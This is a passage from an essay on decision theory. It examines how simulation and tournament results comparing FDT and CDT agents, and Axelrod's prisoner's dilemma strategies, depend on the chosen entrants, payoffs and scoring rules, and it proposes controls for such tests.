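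Topper hopes that such experiments will settle the matter better than philosophical argument. They show that an agent can earn more if she is disposed to leave money behind. But the program gives each agent a disposition before the predictor examines her, and rewards her for everything the disposition brings about. The program therefore tests whole theories, like the test Greene proposes, and a causalist who judges single acts could have accepted the result in advance.

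### A game that depends on how CDT agents estimate

In Topper's third game, each agent guesses a number from 0 to 100 and scores higher the closer her guess is to two-thirds of the average guess. Some agents guess at random. An FDT agent assumes that all FDT agents will guess the same number, and takes everyone's guesses into account. Topper's CDT agents ignore the other CDT agents when they estimate the average.

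When random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents each make up a third of the population, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05. The FDT guess is exactly two-thirds of the expected average. Over time the population settles at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents, whether it starts with equal thirds or with 80% CDT agents. If no random guessers are left and there is no mutation, both kinds of agent guess 0 and neither has an advantage.

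Topper admits that his model of CDT here is rather shallow. Nothing in CDT requires an agent to ignore a third of the other players. One person's guess hardly affects the average of 10,000 guesses, so a CDT agent who estimated everyone else's guesses accurately would do almost as well as an FDT agent. The stable mix of 78% and 22% therefore depends on giving CDT agents a poor method of estimation, even though it doesn't depend on where the population starts.

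### Tit-for-tat and the other entrants

Tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod give a better idea of how much a ranking can depend on the other entrants. In 1979 he invited researchers to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the fourteen entries, along with a program that chose at random, played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It had the highest total score and won again in a second tournament with 63 programs.

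Tit-for-tat is a strategy for one kind of game and not a decision theory, but Axelrod's tournaments rank strategies by total winnings, as the argument from wealth ranks theories. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Rapoport, Seale and Colman test how the ranking changes when the tournament does. They kept the scores from Axelrod's first tournament but divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and sent the highest scorer in each group to a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible divisions. A program labelled T&C won 30.0% of these tournaments, one labelled S&R won 24.8%, and tit-for-tat won 11.0%.

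The original result also depended heavily on two weaker entrants, Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". The top eight programs were never the first to defect, so they scored almost the same against each other and differed mainly in their scores against the kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against Graaskamp, while T&C scored 310. If we remove Graaskamp and average the remaining scores, T&C gets 514 and tit-for-tat gets 498, which reverses the order of the top two. In a tournament among only the top eight, tit-for-tat shares last place with three others.

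The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Tit-for-tat can never score more than its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It therefore comes last if we rank the programs by how many opponents they outscored. Rapoport and colleagues found no significant correlation between this ranking and the ranking by total points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that outscored more opponents tended to earn fewer points overall.

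Axelrod used one set of payoffs: 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating alone. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would not have won if the reward for defecting alone had been much larger. They cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. A larger and more varied field can also change the result. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 176 strategies play a tournament 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never wins.

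These studies suggest some controls for tests of decision theories. A simulation like Topper's should include EDT, several versions of CDT, and opponents that try to exploit each theory. The researcher should also remove each entrant in turn, as we did with Graaskamp, to see whether the winner depends on one of them. They should vary the payoffs, starting populations and accuracy of signals, and report how often each theory wins as well as its average lead. In Weatherson's game, someone who tried only x = 400 would not discover that EDT wins when x is below 60, however many times they ran it.
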